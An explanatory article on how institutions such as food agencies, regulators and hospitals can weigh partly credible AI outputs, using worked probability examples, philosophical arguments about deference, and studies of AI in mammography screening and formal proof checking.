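# How much weight institutions should give AI outputs that are only partly credible

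## What it means to give an AI output partial weight

Giving an AI output partial weight means letting it shift a decision by a set amount, alongside everything else the institution knows, without letting it settle the decision. Hospitals, regulators, forecasting centres and other institutions now get some of their evidence from AI systems, as scores, flags, forecasts or summaries. Many of these outputs are accurate enough to be worth considering but wrong too often to accept unchecked. Institutions have long had to combine fallible sources, but the volume of AI outputs is a newer difficulty. One piece of software can assess every case an institution handles, and often nobody has worked out how much weight each assessment should get.

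A hypothetical food agency checks consignments at a port, using an AI tool that processes their records and flags the consignments it classifies as contaminated. The tool has flagged a load of fresh peppers, but the inspector who opened the container saw nothing wrong. A laboratory test would take a week, so the agency has to decide whether to hold the peppers or release them before it has the result.

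Real agencies are close to this position. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot that used machine learning to pick out seafood shipments likely to break import rules. It started a third phase in August 2022, using data from millions of import entries a year, partly to learn how such models could best complement its field operations. *The European Union launches new AI tool to boost food safety controls* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) describes TraceMap, a European Commission platform that national authorities can use to trace contamination and detect fraud. The EU's food alert system logged 5,250 notifications in 2024, about a third of them border rejections.

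Slides from the FDA's food programme state that its models "enhance (not replace)" the existing targeting of risky products. That wording rules out both ignoring the models and handing the decision over to them, but it allows any weight in between.

The flag, the inspection and the laboratory test are evidence streams, meaning separate sources of information that bear on one decision. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Food Safety Authority, similarly sorts evidence into "lines" of similar type. It defines reliability as the extent to which the information is correct, counting both systematic bias and random error. For a source that produces thousands of outputs, reliability means how often, or how closely, the source is right on a stated kind of case. The kind of case has to be stated because a tool could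 do well on pesticide residues in fruit and badly on bacteria in shellfish.

Hardy and colleagues distinguish reliability from relevance, which is what a piece of evidence would contribute if it were fully reliable. A tool that predicts faulty paperwork almost perfectly may still add little evidence about whether the peppers are safe to eat.

A source is partly credible when an institution knows that it is informative but also knows that it errs, or is unsure how often it errs. The agency's tool and its inspector are both partly credible. Under graded reliance, an institution adjusts such a source's influence to match its demonstrated reliability, somewhere between no influence and full deference. Deference means adopting the AI output in place of one's own assessment.

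### What people mean when they say they trust the tool

The agency's staff may mean quite different things when they say whether they trust the tool. Some will be thinking of its error rate. It flags 85% of contaminated consignments, but also 10% of clean ones.

Others will wonder how far the agency can rely on those figures. Suppose the 85% came from a trial with 20 contaminated consignments, of which the tool caught 17. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. If the tool had caught 1,700 out of 2,000, the plausible range would be about 83% to 86%. The tool might be identical in both cases, but the agency would know more about it after the larger trial. Even a large trial leaves some doubt, because the test cases may have come from another port or from last year's suppliers.

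The third is influence, which is how far a flag changes what happens to a consignment. Influence can be completely unrelated to the other two. An untested tool that automatically blocks containers has far more influence than an accurate one that nobody consults.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug makers, distinguishes a model's credibility from its influence. It defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, established by collecting evidence. This definition covers both the error rate and how much is known about it. "Model influence" is the contribution of the AI evidence relative to the other evidence on the same question.

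In one of the draft's hypothetical cases, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug from images. The FDA rates the model's influence as low because the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch, though this test doesn't change the model's error rate. In another case, an AI model alone determines which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which must stay for 24 hours of monitoring. The FDA expects that model's influence to be high.

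Researchers who study how people use AI advice draw a related distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately, by following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A person may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Most of the experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, so their numbers may not apply to trained inspectors, but the distinction between trust and reliance does not depend on those numbers. An agency that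 surveys its staff about trust will not have measured the tool's error rate or its influence.

The tone of an output is no better as a guide. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*. Google's Gemini reported the winners of two American college football games on New Year's Day 2026 before either game had begun. One result turned out right and the other wrong, but Gemini had stated both in the same matter-of-fact way.

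Coglianese argues that experience can validate a tool built for a specific, repeatable task, because an agency can count how often the tool is right. An agency can't do this for a one-of-a-kind question, such as where to set a national ozone standard, and he thinks officials have to do the underlying analysis for such questions themselves. The calculations below are possible because flagging consignments is a repeatable task.

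### Intended weight and actual weight

An institution can write down how far an AI output should move a decision, which is the output's intended weight. Its actual weight is how far decisions move when the output changes, and nobody can find that by reading the rule.

Suppose the agency's rule treats a flag as one consideration among several. Inspectors on a busy shift may still hold every flagged consignment regardless of what else they have seen. Following a flag when their other evidence shows it to be wrong is automation bias. Under the same rule, inspectors who have seen a run of false alarms may start letting flagged consignments through, including the contaminated ones, which is under-reliance.

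How often staff agree with an AI tool does not show how much weight they give it. Raees and Papangelis describe two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the AI advice, and the switch fraction is the share of initial decisions that people change after seeing it. An inspector who would have held the flagged consignments anyway has a high agreement fraction, even though the tool had no effect on the outcome. The switch fraction comes closer to measuring influence, but it requires the inspector to record a view before seeing the flag. It also doesn't measure whether the switches were improvements.

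### How far one flag should move a probability

To set an intended weight, an institution starts with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often an output occurs when a claim is true as when it is false. The tool flags 85% of contaminated consignments and 10% of clean ones, so a flag's likelihood ratio is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5.

Suppose 10% of arriving consignments are contaminated. Out of 1,000, 100 are contaminated and 900 are clean. The tool flags 85 of the contaminated ones and 90 of the clean ones, 175 in all. A flag therefore raises the probability of contamination from 10% to 85 in 175, or about 49%.

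Odds give the same result faster. Before the flag, the odds of contamination are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 8.5 gives odds of 8.5 to 9, which is again a probability of about 49% (8.5 divided by 17.5). This method, called Bayesian updating, multiplies the odds that held before the new evidence by how strongly that evidence favours one answer over the other. The absence of a flag is also evidence. Of the 825 consignments the tool leaves unflagged, 15 are contaminated, so the probability of contamination for an unflagged one drops to just under 2%.

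Uncertainty about the tool's false-alarm rate affects how to interpret a flag much more than uncertainty about how much contamination it catches. If the tool catches 64% of contaminated consignments, the low end of the small trial's range, a flagged consignment has a 42% chance of being contaminated. If it catches 95%, the chance is 51%. But the chance is 65% if the tool flags 5% of clean consignments, and 32% if it flags 20% of them. An agency that has mostly tested whether the tool catches contamination has therefore focused on the error rate that matters less for interpreting a flag.

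### When the tool produces a probability

Some tools produce a probability instead of a flag, and the agency can then check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated tool assigns a 30% chance of contamination to each of 200 consignments, about 60 should prove contaminated. If the laboratory finds 90, the real frequency is 45% and the tool's figure is too low.

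A tool that assigned 10% to every consignment at this port would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which container to open. The Brier score reflects this failing. It is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting a contaminated consignment as 1 and a clean one as 0, and lower scores are better. If a tool gives 0.8 to a consignment that proves contaminated and 0.3 to one that proves clean, the squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score for the pair is 0.065.

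The same measure can compare ways of treating the agency's original flag, once each is written as a pair of probabilities.

| Treatment of the flag | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Defer to it | 100% | 0% | 0.105 |
| Give it partial weight | 49% | 2% | 0.058 |

Deference does worse here than having no tool, and partial weight does better than either. The tool is informative, but treating its flags as certain adds more error than the information removes, because the 90 false alarms and 15 misses in every 1,000 consignments each count as full errors. This result depends on these particular rates, and deference would do much better with a tool that had very few false alarms.

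### Why the accuracy figure is the wrong weight

Of every 1,000 consignments, the tool correctly flags 85 contaminated ones and correctly leaves 810 clean ones alone, so a vendor could fairly advertise it as 89.5% accurate. A tool that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate at the same port.

A flagged consignment has a 49% chance of being contaminated, though the 89.5% figure is easily mistaken for that chance. Much of the gap comes from how rare contamination is. If only 1% of consignments were contaminated, a flag from a tool with the same error rates would mean a chance of about 8%. The chance rises to 85% for shipments from a supplier with a 40% contamination record, so no single number for the tool could be right in both cases.

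The flag's effect also depends on the other evidence. The inspector found nothing wrong with the peppers. If that had lowered the probability from 10% to 5%, the flag would raise it to about 31%, well short of 49%. This calculation assumes that the tool and the inspector do not tend to err on the same consignments. Once an accurate laboratory result arrives, the flag should hardly matter, even though the tool has not changed.

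The consequences of errors determine whether 31% is enough to hold a consignment, but they do not change the 31% itself. Hardy and colleagues similarly want assessors to report the range of answers that remain possible, and to reduce it to a single answer only where decision-makers have agreed on how much support is enough, because that choice is a matter of managing risk. For the peppers, the choice depends on how much a week in storage would spoil them and how badly the suspected contaminant could hurt the people who eat them.

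## When to verify an output, defer to it or weigh it

If the agency could test the peppers in five minutes, it would run the test and act on the result instead of deciding how much weight the flag deserves. Weighing an AI output is useful when checking it would be too expensive or too slow, so an institution should find out how much money and time a check would take before it works out a weight.

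### Outputs that can be checked

An extreme example comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

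Several separate checks support their certificate. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem the code proves is the one stated in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running his own checks on all 175,187 files, also without errors.

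This proof would deserve the same credit even if Claude's previous hundred proofs in number theory had all been wrong. Nobody had to understand the proof first, either. The day after Rubinstein's computers finished, his 265-page guide for human readers was still a working draft that left thirteen hypotheses unproved.

But a check supports only what it covers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of code that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem but allows the numbers to be zero, which makes the statement false. The post also discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 of those cases it did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only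 a corollary. The corollary deserves full weight, but for the conjecture a reader still has to rely on the model's record or on a mathematician's reading of the paper.

The agency can split its tool's outputs in the same way. Suppose the tool flagged the peppers partly because the exporter's certificate had expired. An officer can look up the certificate in a minute, after which the tool's error rate on certificates doesn't matter. But nobody can look up whether the peppers are contaminated, and the inspector's visit doesn't settle it either, so the agency has to weigh what the inspector saw together with the flag.

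Even when a conclusive test exists, an institution can use the tool's record to help decide where to apply the test. Testing the 175 flagged consignments in every 1,000 would find 85 of the 100 contaminated ones, whereas testing 175 at random would find 17 or 18.

### The argument for deferring to a better source

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with a more reliable source's verdict when there is no easy way to check it. Preemptionists hold that the verdict should replace the person's own reasons. The person still has those reasons but does not count them, much as a driver stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry. This view comes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, which Linda Zagzebski adapted to belief.

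Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's main argument, usually called the track-record argument. Suppose you know that an authority is wrong less often than you are over some range of cases. You make up your own mind first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight wherever you disagree. Your error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where the extra weight changes your mind, but stays at your own higher rate in the other disagreements, so you would do better to adopt the authority's answer every time. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, restates the argument for AI systems and calls any mixture of your own judgment and the AI's a "half-measure" that risks lowering accuracy.

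The arithmetic supports Raz. Suppose a tool and an officer each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the tool is right 90% of the time and the officer 70%. Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and that the tool's errors are independent of the officer's.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Tool wrong** | 7 | 3 |

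Deferring to the tool every time gives 90 right answers. If the officer instead keeps the original view in a random half of the 34 disagreements, the total falls to 80. Zagzebski cites experiments with a similar result, in which people and rats predicted whether a light would flash green or red. It flashed green 75% of the time. The rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time, while people chose green about 75% of the time, which would make them right only about 62.5% of the time.

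All this depends on Raz's premise that no other relevant information is available. In the table, that means the officer cannot tell the 7 disagreements in which the tool is wrong from the 27 in which it is right. Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority*, which defends a limited version of preemptionism, gives a reason why the premise might often hold. It argues that an authority's belief typically comes from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. That is plausible for software that processes the same X-ray as the radiologist using it, but false of the food agency's tool, which processes records and has no data from inside the container.

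### The argument for weighing

Lackey defends the rival total evidence view, that an authority's judgment is one reason among others, though it may be a very strong one. She compares experts to expert witnesses, who advise a jury without dictating its verdict.

One of Lackey's objections to preemptionism concerns outrageous advice. Zagzebski accepts that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop treating that doctor as an authority. But the patient can only recognise the prescription as outrageous by comparing it with what they already know about pills, and Lackey points out that this comparison is a form of weighing. *Preemptive Authority* notes that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so surprise alone is a poor reason to reject a verdict. Lackey adds that even someone who always follows the authority could still count their own reasons and find them outweighed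 every time.

She also denies that always following the authority gives the best results, and argues that a person would do better to follow it except when certain that it is wrong. This is true only if the person's certainty is a good guide. Suppose the officer finds 20 of the 100 questions easy, and is right on 98% of those and 63% of the rest, which still averages 70%. Using the officer's answers on the 20 easy questions and the tool's on the other 80 gives about 92 right answers, slightly better than the 90 from always deferring. If the officer feels just as certain about those 20 questions but is right on only 85% of them, the same policy gives 89, one fewer than always deferring.

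It can be hard to tell whether an authority has already considered one's own reasons. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, ordered 5,500 feet and a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but could not know whether the instructor had considered his reasons for the original plan. An institution using software is often better placed because it can find out which data the software takes in.

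Jäger also describes an argument by Katherine Dormandy. If a person has a good reason for a claim and then learns that an authority believes it too, the two together can make the claim more probable than the authority's belief alone would. In the table, when the tool and the officer agree, they are right in 63 of 66 cases, or about 95%. When they disagree, the tool is right in 27 of 34, or about 79%. The officer's opinion never changes which answer is more likely, but agreement raises the probability that the tool is right above 90%, and disagreement lowers it.

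That difference can change a decision. If the agency releases only consignments it is at least 85% sure are clean, a "clean" verdict from the tool is enough only when the officer agrees. Always stating 90% confidence in the tool's answer gives a Brier score of 0.090, and using the officer's view as well improves it to 0.084.

Raz's argument counts right and wrong answers, and Jäger notes that Zagzebski likewise writes about believing a claim outright, not about degrees of belief. The warning against half-measures therefore holds for an institution that needs a single yes-or-no answer, knows only how often each source is right on average, and minds both kinds of error equally. Some critics of preemptionism also accept it for a person who knows nothing about the subject and has a highly reliable authority to follow. The food agency needs a probability that it can compare with the costs of holding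 or releasing the peppers, so even a weaker source can be worth counting. (The exact condition under which a weaker source deserves no weight is part of calculating the weight.)

Preemptionists also reply that weighing counts the same reason twice if the authority has already used it. Jäger doubts that they can make this general, because learning that an authority relied on your reason is some evidence that it was a good one. Double counting is still a real problem for the agency, though. If an officer distrusts the peppers because of the supplier's history, and the tool has already processed that history, adding the officer's suspicion at full strength exaggerates the evidence. The agency can correct for this by reducing the suspicion's weight by the amount of the overlap, without dropping everything else the officer knows.

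A more practical argument for deference is that people weigh evidence badly. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who observes that someone worried about being biased has no guarantee that further deliberation will be less biased. An individual may have no good way around this, but an institution can use past cases to set the weights in advance, so that an officer does not have to invent them while handling a particular consignment.

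### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange applies this dispute to AI. He argues that some AI systems are artificial epistemic authorities, which play a role like that of human authorities because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some domain. But he rejects the idea that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons, adapting three objections from the debate about human experts.

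One objection is uncritical deference. Users who know that a system usually outperforms them may assume it has already accounted for what they know, even when it hasn't. Experiments can test whether they do this. Another is entrenchment, in which people come to rely on a bad authority and lose the means of noticing that it is bad. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can shape what users see and shows no hesitation or self-doubt. The point about hesitation does not apply to a tool that gives one consignment a 55% chance of contamination and another 97%, provided those probabilities are well calibrated.

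His remaining objection is that a doctor who drops her own reading of a scan in favour of an unexplained diagnosis no longer has any medical reasons for what she believes. The system's track record may be a good reason to accept the diagnosis, but it won't help her explain it or notice if this patient is unusual.

Lange proposes instead that users treat an AI output as a contributory reason, to integrate with their own reasons. He lists four conditions under which they should withhold or reconsider deference. To apply them to the peppers, the agency needs to know how accurate its inspector is. Suppose the inspector finds fault with 55% of contaminated consignments and 5% of clean ones. These rates fit the earlier example, in which the probability of contamination fell from 10% to 5% when the inspector saw nothing wrong. The inspector then judges 91% of consignments correctly, and the tool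 89.5%.

| Lange's condition | The flagged peppers |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Not met, if the tool's trial covered fresh produce at this port |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | Unclear: 90 of every 175 flags are false alarms |
| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | Met, if the inspector counts as an authority |
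| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | Met: the inspector opened the container |

The agency should therefore not simply defer to the flag. The conditions don't determine whether it should ignore the flag and put the chance of contamination at 5%, or combine the flag with the inspection and put it at 31%. Lange allows for combining them when he writes of weighing the user's reasoning against the AI's conclusion, but he gives no method.

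The gap is wider for a flagged consignment that nobody has opened. No inspector disagrees, and the agency has no extra evidence. Under Lange's rule, unless the false alarms count as recurring errors, the agency would defer to the flag and treat a 49% chance of contamination as a certainty. For this tool, deference gave a worse Brier score than ignoring the flags.

Lange could reply that such a tool is not an authority. He expects few current systems to qualify, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and some way for users to notice when they should withhold deference. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves the agency without a rule for a tool that is informative and often wrong. Although Lange calls AI outputs contributory reasons, his rule is closer to a choice between deferring and not deferring than to a way of giving outputs different weights.

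The four conditions still help the agency decide whether a weight it has already calculated applies to the case at hand. A domain mismatch or a systematic bias means the flag's likelihood ratio of 8.5 may be wrong, so the agency should stop using that ratio until it has measured the tool again. An inspector's disagreement or new evidence gives the agency something else to combine with the flag, but doesn't make the ratio wrong. Lange also expects the conditions to slow the loss of human skill, since staff must remain able to recognise them.

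Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, proposes that someone who completely trusts an adviser's judgement but has evidence the adviser lacks should believe roughly what they expect the adviser would believe with that evidence. For the peppers, this means starting from the 49% that the flag supports and adding the inspection, which gives 31% again. If the tool can process inspection results, the agency could enter them and run it again, as Lange also suggests. An institution can therefore completely trust how a source evaluates evidence and still depart from its output.

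### Authority, instrument or second opinion

Some philosophers would refuse to call software an authority. Lange describes a view on which an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. He rejects it because he thinks AI systems plainly serve as authorities already. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority.

The alternative is to treat an AI tool as an instrument, like a thermometer, which people rely on because someone has tested it. Durán and Jongsma, whom Lange cites, take the related position that trust in medical AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and does not necessarily require transparency.

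Treating the tool as an instrument removes one argument for deference. Jäger describes Arnon Keren's view that people who tell you something invite you to trust them, and that trusting them involves giving up precautions such as consulting your own evidence. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees even between people. The issue hardly arises with a thermometer, because checking its reading against a second one doesn't wrong anyone.

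Whether the agency calls its tool an authority or an instrument doesn't determine how much weight the output should get. Shops rely almost completely on their scales, but other instruments give only a rough indication. The flag's likelihood ratio is 8.5 under either label.

Lackey treats experts as advisers and suggests that people who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can still judge which one explains things clearly and answers questions well. Those qualities are a poor guide to a language model's reliability, because a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Explanations are more useful when they contain something staff can check, such as the expired certificate.

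An institution can also treat AI and human judgements as opinions on the same case. According to Lange, Kempt and Nagel argue for using human second opinions to resolve disagreements between AI systems and human experts in clinical diagnosis. Suppose the agency calls a second, equally good inspector whenever the tool and the first inspector disagree, and lets the second inspector decide. If the tool and both inspectors make their errors independently, the agency would need the second inspector for about 173 of every 1,000 consignments. It would hold about 72 of the 100 contaminated consignments and 11 of the 900 clean ones, whereas holding everything the tool flags would mean holding 85 contaminated consignments and 90 clean ones. Two inspectors looking at the same peppers will probably miss some of the same problems, so the real benefit would be smaller.

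This arrangement limits the expensive second inspection to disputed cases, but it also discards information. If both inspectors find nothing wrong with a flagged consignment, the agency releases it. The chance that it is contaminated is still about 17%, compared with 10% for an average arrival, because the flag is still evidence of contamination. The agency must combine the flag with both inspection results before it can judge whether that risk is low enough.

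## Choosing the output's role in the decision

Institutions usually control how much an AI output counts by giving it a role rather than a numerical weight. A hospital might let software choose which scans a second doctor reads without deciding how much a high score should raise the estimated probability of cancer. A role is easier to write into a procedure than a likelihood ratio, and managers can check whether staff followed it. The role still sets an intended weight, because it limits which decisions the output can change.

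The table lists seven roles, roughly in order of influence, as they would work at the food agency. A miss is a contaminated consignment that the agency releases, and a needless hold is a clean one that it stops.

| Role | What the flag does | Error it reduces | Error it increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred | Nothing, because staff never see it | Mistakes the tool would have introduced | Mistakes the tool would have prevented |
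| Background information | Informs staff, with no rule about how to use it | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |
| Tie-breaker | Decides cases on which inspectors disagree | Misses, if the agency used to release disputed cases | Needless holds, if the agency used to release disputed cases |
| Second reader | Prompts another look at a consignment that an inspector passed | Misses | Needless holds |
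| Triage | Decides which consignments get more scrutiny | Misses among flagged consignments | Misses among unflagged consignments |
| Veto | Blocks release, whatever the inspector found | Misses | Needless holds |
| Default with human override | Takes effect unless an officer steps in | Inspectors' lapses | Tool errors that nobody corrects |

The order is rough because an output's influence also depends on how often its role is used. A tie-breaker, for example, has a lot of influence where inspectors often disagree.

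### The probability at which to act

Most of these roles trade one kind of error for another, so the agency has to decide how bad each kind is. Suppose a needless hold causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 4. If the probability of contamination is *p*, the average loss is 1 − *p* from holding the consignment and 4*p* from releasing it. Holding is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. In general, the action threshold is the loss from a needless hold divided by the sum of the two losses.

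The flagged peppers, which passed inspection, have a 31% chance of being contaminated. Holding them leads to an average loss of 0.69 units and releasing them to an average loss of 1.24, so the agency should hold them. If releasing contaminated peppers caused a loss of only 1.5 units, the threshold for holding peppers would be a 40% chance of contamination, and the agency should release these.

The formula assumes that correct decisions cause no losses, and its result is only as good as the cost ratio used. Choosing that ratio means weighing spoiled food against sick people, a policy decision on which the tool's developer has no special expertise. Yet a tool that produces only flags has a built-in cut-off, which implies a weighting of the two errors. An agency that can get the underlying probability can apply its own threshold instead.

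An output can change a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. For a product that is contaminated 1% of the time, a flag raises the chance of contamination to about 8%, still well below the 20% threshold. The agency shouldn't hold such a consignment on the flag alone, however much its staff trust the tool.

### Acting on either warning or only on both

When two sources can each raise a warning, the agency can hold a consignment if either one does, or only if both do. Holding on either warning catches more contamination than requiring both, but it also causes more needless holds. The table gives rounded figures for 1,000 consignments, 100 of them contaminated, where an inspector opens all 1,000. It uses the same error rates as before and assumes that the tool and the inspector err independently.

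| Hold when | Contaminated held | Clean held | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | Total cost if a miss costs 4 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector finds fault | 55 | 45 | 135 | 225 | 495 |
| Tool flags | 85 | 90 | 120 | **150** | 240 |
| Either | 93 | 131 | 144 | 158 | **198** |
| Both | 47 | 5 | **111** | 218 | 537 |

The best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless hold. The both rule is best when a miss is twice as bad, and the either rule is best when a miss is ten times as bad.

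With a cost of 4, the agency does best to hold every flagged consignment and release every unflagged one, whatever the inspector finds. A flagged consignment that passes inspection still has a 31% chance of being contaminated, which is above the 20% threshold. An unflagged one that fails inspection has a 17% chance, which is below it. The inspection changes the probabilities, but not enough to change the decision. This policy doesn't justify treating a flag as certain, which gave a worse Brier score than ignoring the tool. The agency can hold every flagged consignment while believing that about half of them are clean.

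Cancelling the inspections based on this table would be rash. If the tool actually flags 20% of clean consignments instead of 10%, a flagged consignment that passes inspection has only an 18% chance of being contaminated, and the inspection result then determines the decision. The either rule also catches fewer contaminated consignments than the table shows if the tool and the inspector tend to miss the same ones.

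### Barred, background information and tie-breaker

The Idaho Office of Administrative Hearings' *Guidelines for Administrative Law Judges Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) give AI outputs no weight in most work on cases. The office's judges, who hear contested cases involving state agencies, may not use AI to draft or outline orders, do legal research, analyse evidence, or detect whether a party's submission was written by AI.

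The office's main reason is that AI tools make errors, such as citing cases that do not exist, and some of these errors will get past human review and affect a person's property or benefits. It also wants judges to weigh evidence independently, and it worries that AI systems will keep private information that judges upload.

The argument about errors is incomplete without a comparison between the errors AI would add and those judges make without it. A judge who must read every cited case anyway should notice a fabricated one. Omissions are a more serious problem, because nothing in an AI summary will alert the judge if it leaves out a ruling that limits an earlier precedent. A ban is a reasonable choice for a body that has not measured how often this happens, but it also means losing any precedents that AI would have found and the judge missed.

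Even in Idaho, AI outputs can have some weight in certain uses. Parties may use AI to prepare their submissions, although a judge can require them to certify that a person has checked anything the AI drafted. Judges may also rely on automatic transcripts of hearings, but they must listen to the passage and cite the recording itself, so the transcript mainly helps them find the right place.

That transcript is background information, and the requirement to check the recording limits the harm the transcript can do. Without such a requirement, background information can have more influence than it seems to. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes Elsa, a language model the FDA introduced to help staff with tasks such as writing and summarising reports. A summary has no formal weight in a decision, but a reviewer who reads only the summary won't consider anything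 it left out, and the summary will then have more influence than anyone decided to give it.

A tie-breaker has a clearer effect. Suppose two inspectors open every consignment and the agency consults the flag only when they disagree. If the errors are independent, they will disagree on about 135 consignments in every 1,000. If the agency followed the flag in those cases, it would hold 72 contaminated consignments and 11 clean ones in all. It would hold 30 contaminated and 2 clean if it released every disputed consignment, and 80 contaminated and 88 clean if it held every disputed consignment.

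The totals of 72 and 11 are the same whether the tool settles disagreements between the two inspectors or the second inspector settles disagreements between the tool and the first, because both procedures follow the majority of three opinions. However, using the tool as the tie-breaker takes 2,000 inspections, while using the second inspector takes about 1,173.

### Second reader

A second reader is meant to catch what the first one missed. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested this role in an online simulation with 231 emergency department doctors in Türkiye. The doctors judged from 20 chest X-rays whether each patient had a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). They then saw each image again with an AI system's annotations and said whether they would order a CT scan.

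The share of subtle cases that the doctors caught rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. A case counted as caught if the doctor had suspected a pneumothorax at first or ordered a scan after seeing the annotation, so the figure could only go up. The doctors also wanted scans in 26.7% of cases, up from 8.1%, although the survey worded the two questions differently. The increase was 31.6 percentage points for patients with a pneumothorax and 5.7 points for those without one.

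A few needless scans seem worth accepting for many fewer misses. However, the researchers included only X-rays that the AI had classified correctly. An AI second reader in real use would also raise false alarms, and wrong outputs have misled readers in other experiments. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how doctors respond to a correct alert than of the balance of errors in a working hospital.

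Institutions can keep an AI output from swaying the first reader by hiding it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this. Two radiologists read each mammogram, a breast X-ray, without seeing the AI result. Any examination with an AI risk score above a set level then went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This is a version of the either rule, but a flag leads only to a discussion, where the radiologists can dismiss false alarms before they recall a patient.

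### Triage in the Swedish mammography trial

A large randomised trial known as MASAI has tested triage, again in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to an AI group or a comparison group. The analysis included 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

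In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

About 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means roughly 110 readings per 100 examinations instead of 200, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction of 44.2%.

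| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay (2026) reports that the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial met its goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that the AI scheme was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) adds that sensitivity also rose from 60% to 71.1% among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see.

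Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which was 6.4 out of 7.95 with AI. It rose mostly because screening found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity is therefore good evidence that the scheme finds more cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

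It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from triage. The food agency example illustrates a possible reason. If two inspectors normally open every consignment and the agency holds anything that either of them faults, it holds 80 contaminated consignments and 88 clean ones. If it instead sends two inspectors only to flagged consignments and one to all the others, inspections fall by 41% and it holds only 49 clean consignments, but it catches only 76 contaminated ones.

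In the MASAI trial, radiologists did less work and found more cancers. A likely explanation for the increase is that they noticed more when they could see the software's marks, or read the high-risk examinations more carefully. Taking a second radiologist away from most examinations is unlikely to have caused it by itself. The software was probably acting as a second reader as well as doing triage, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

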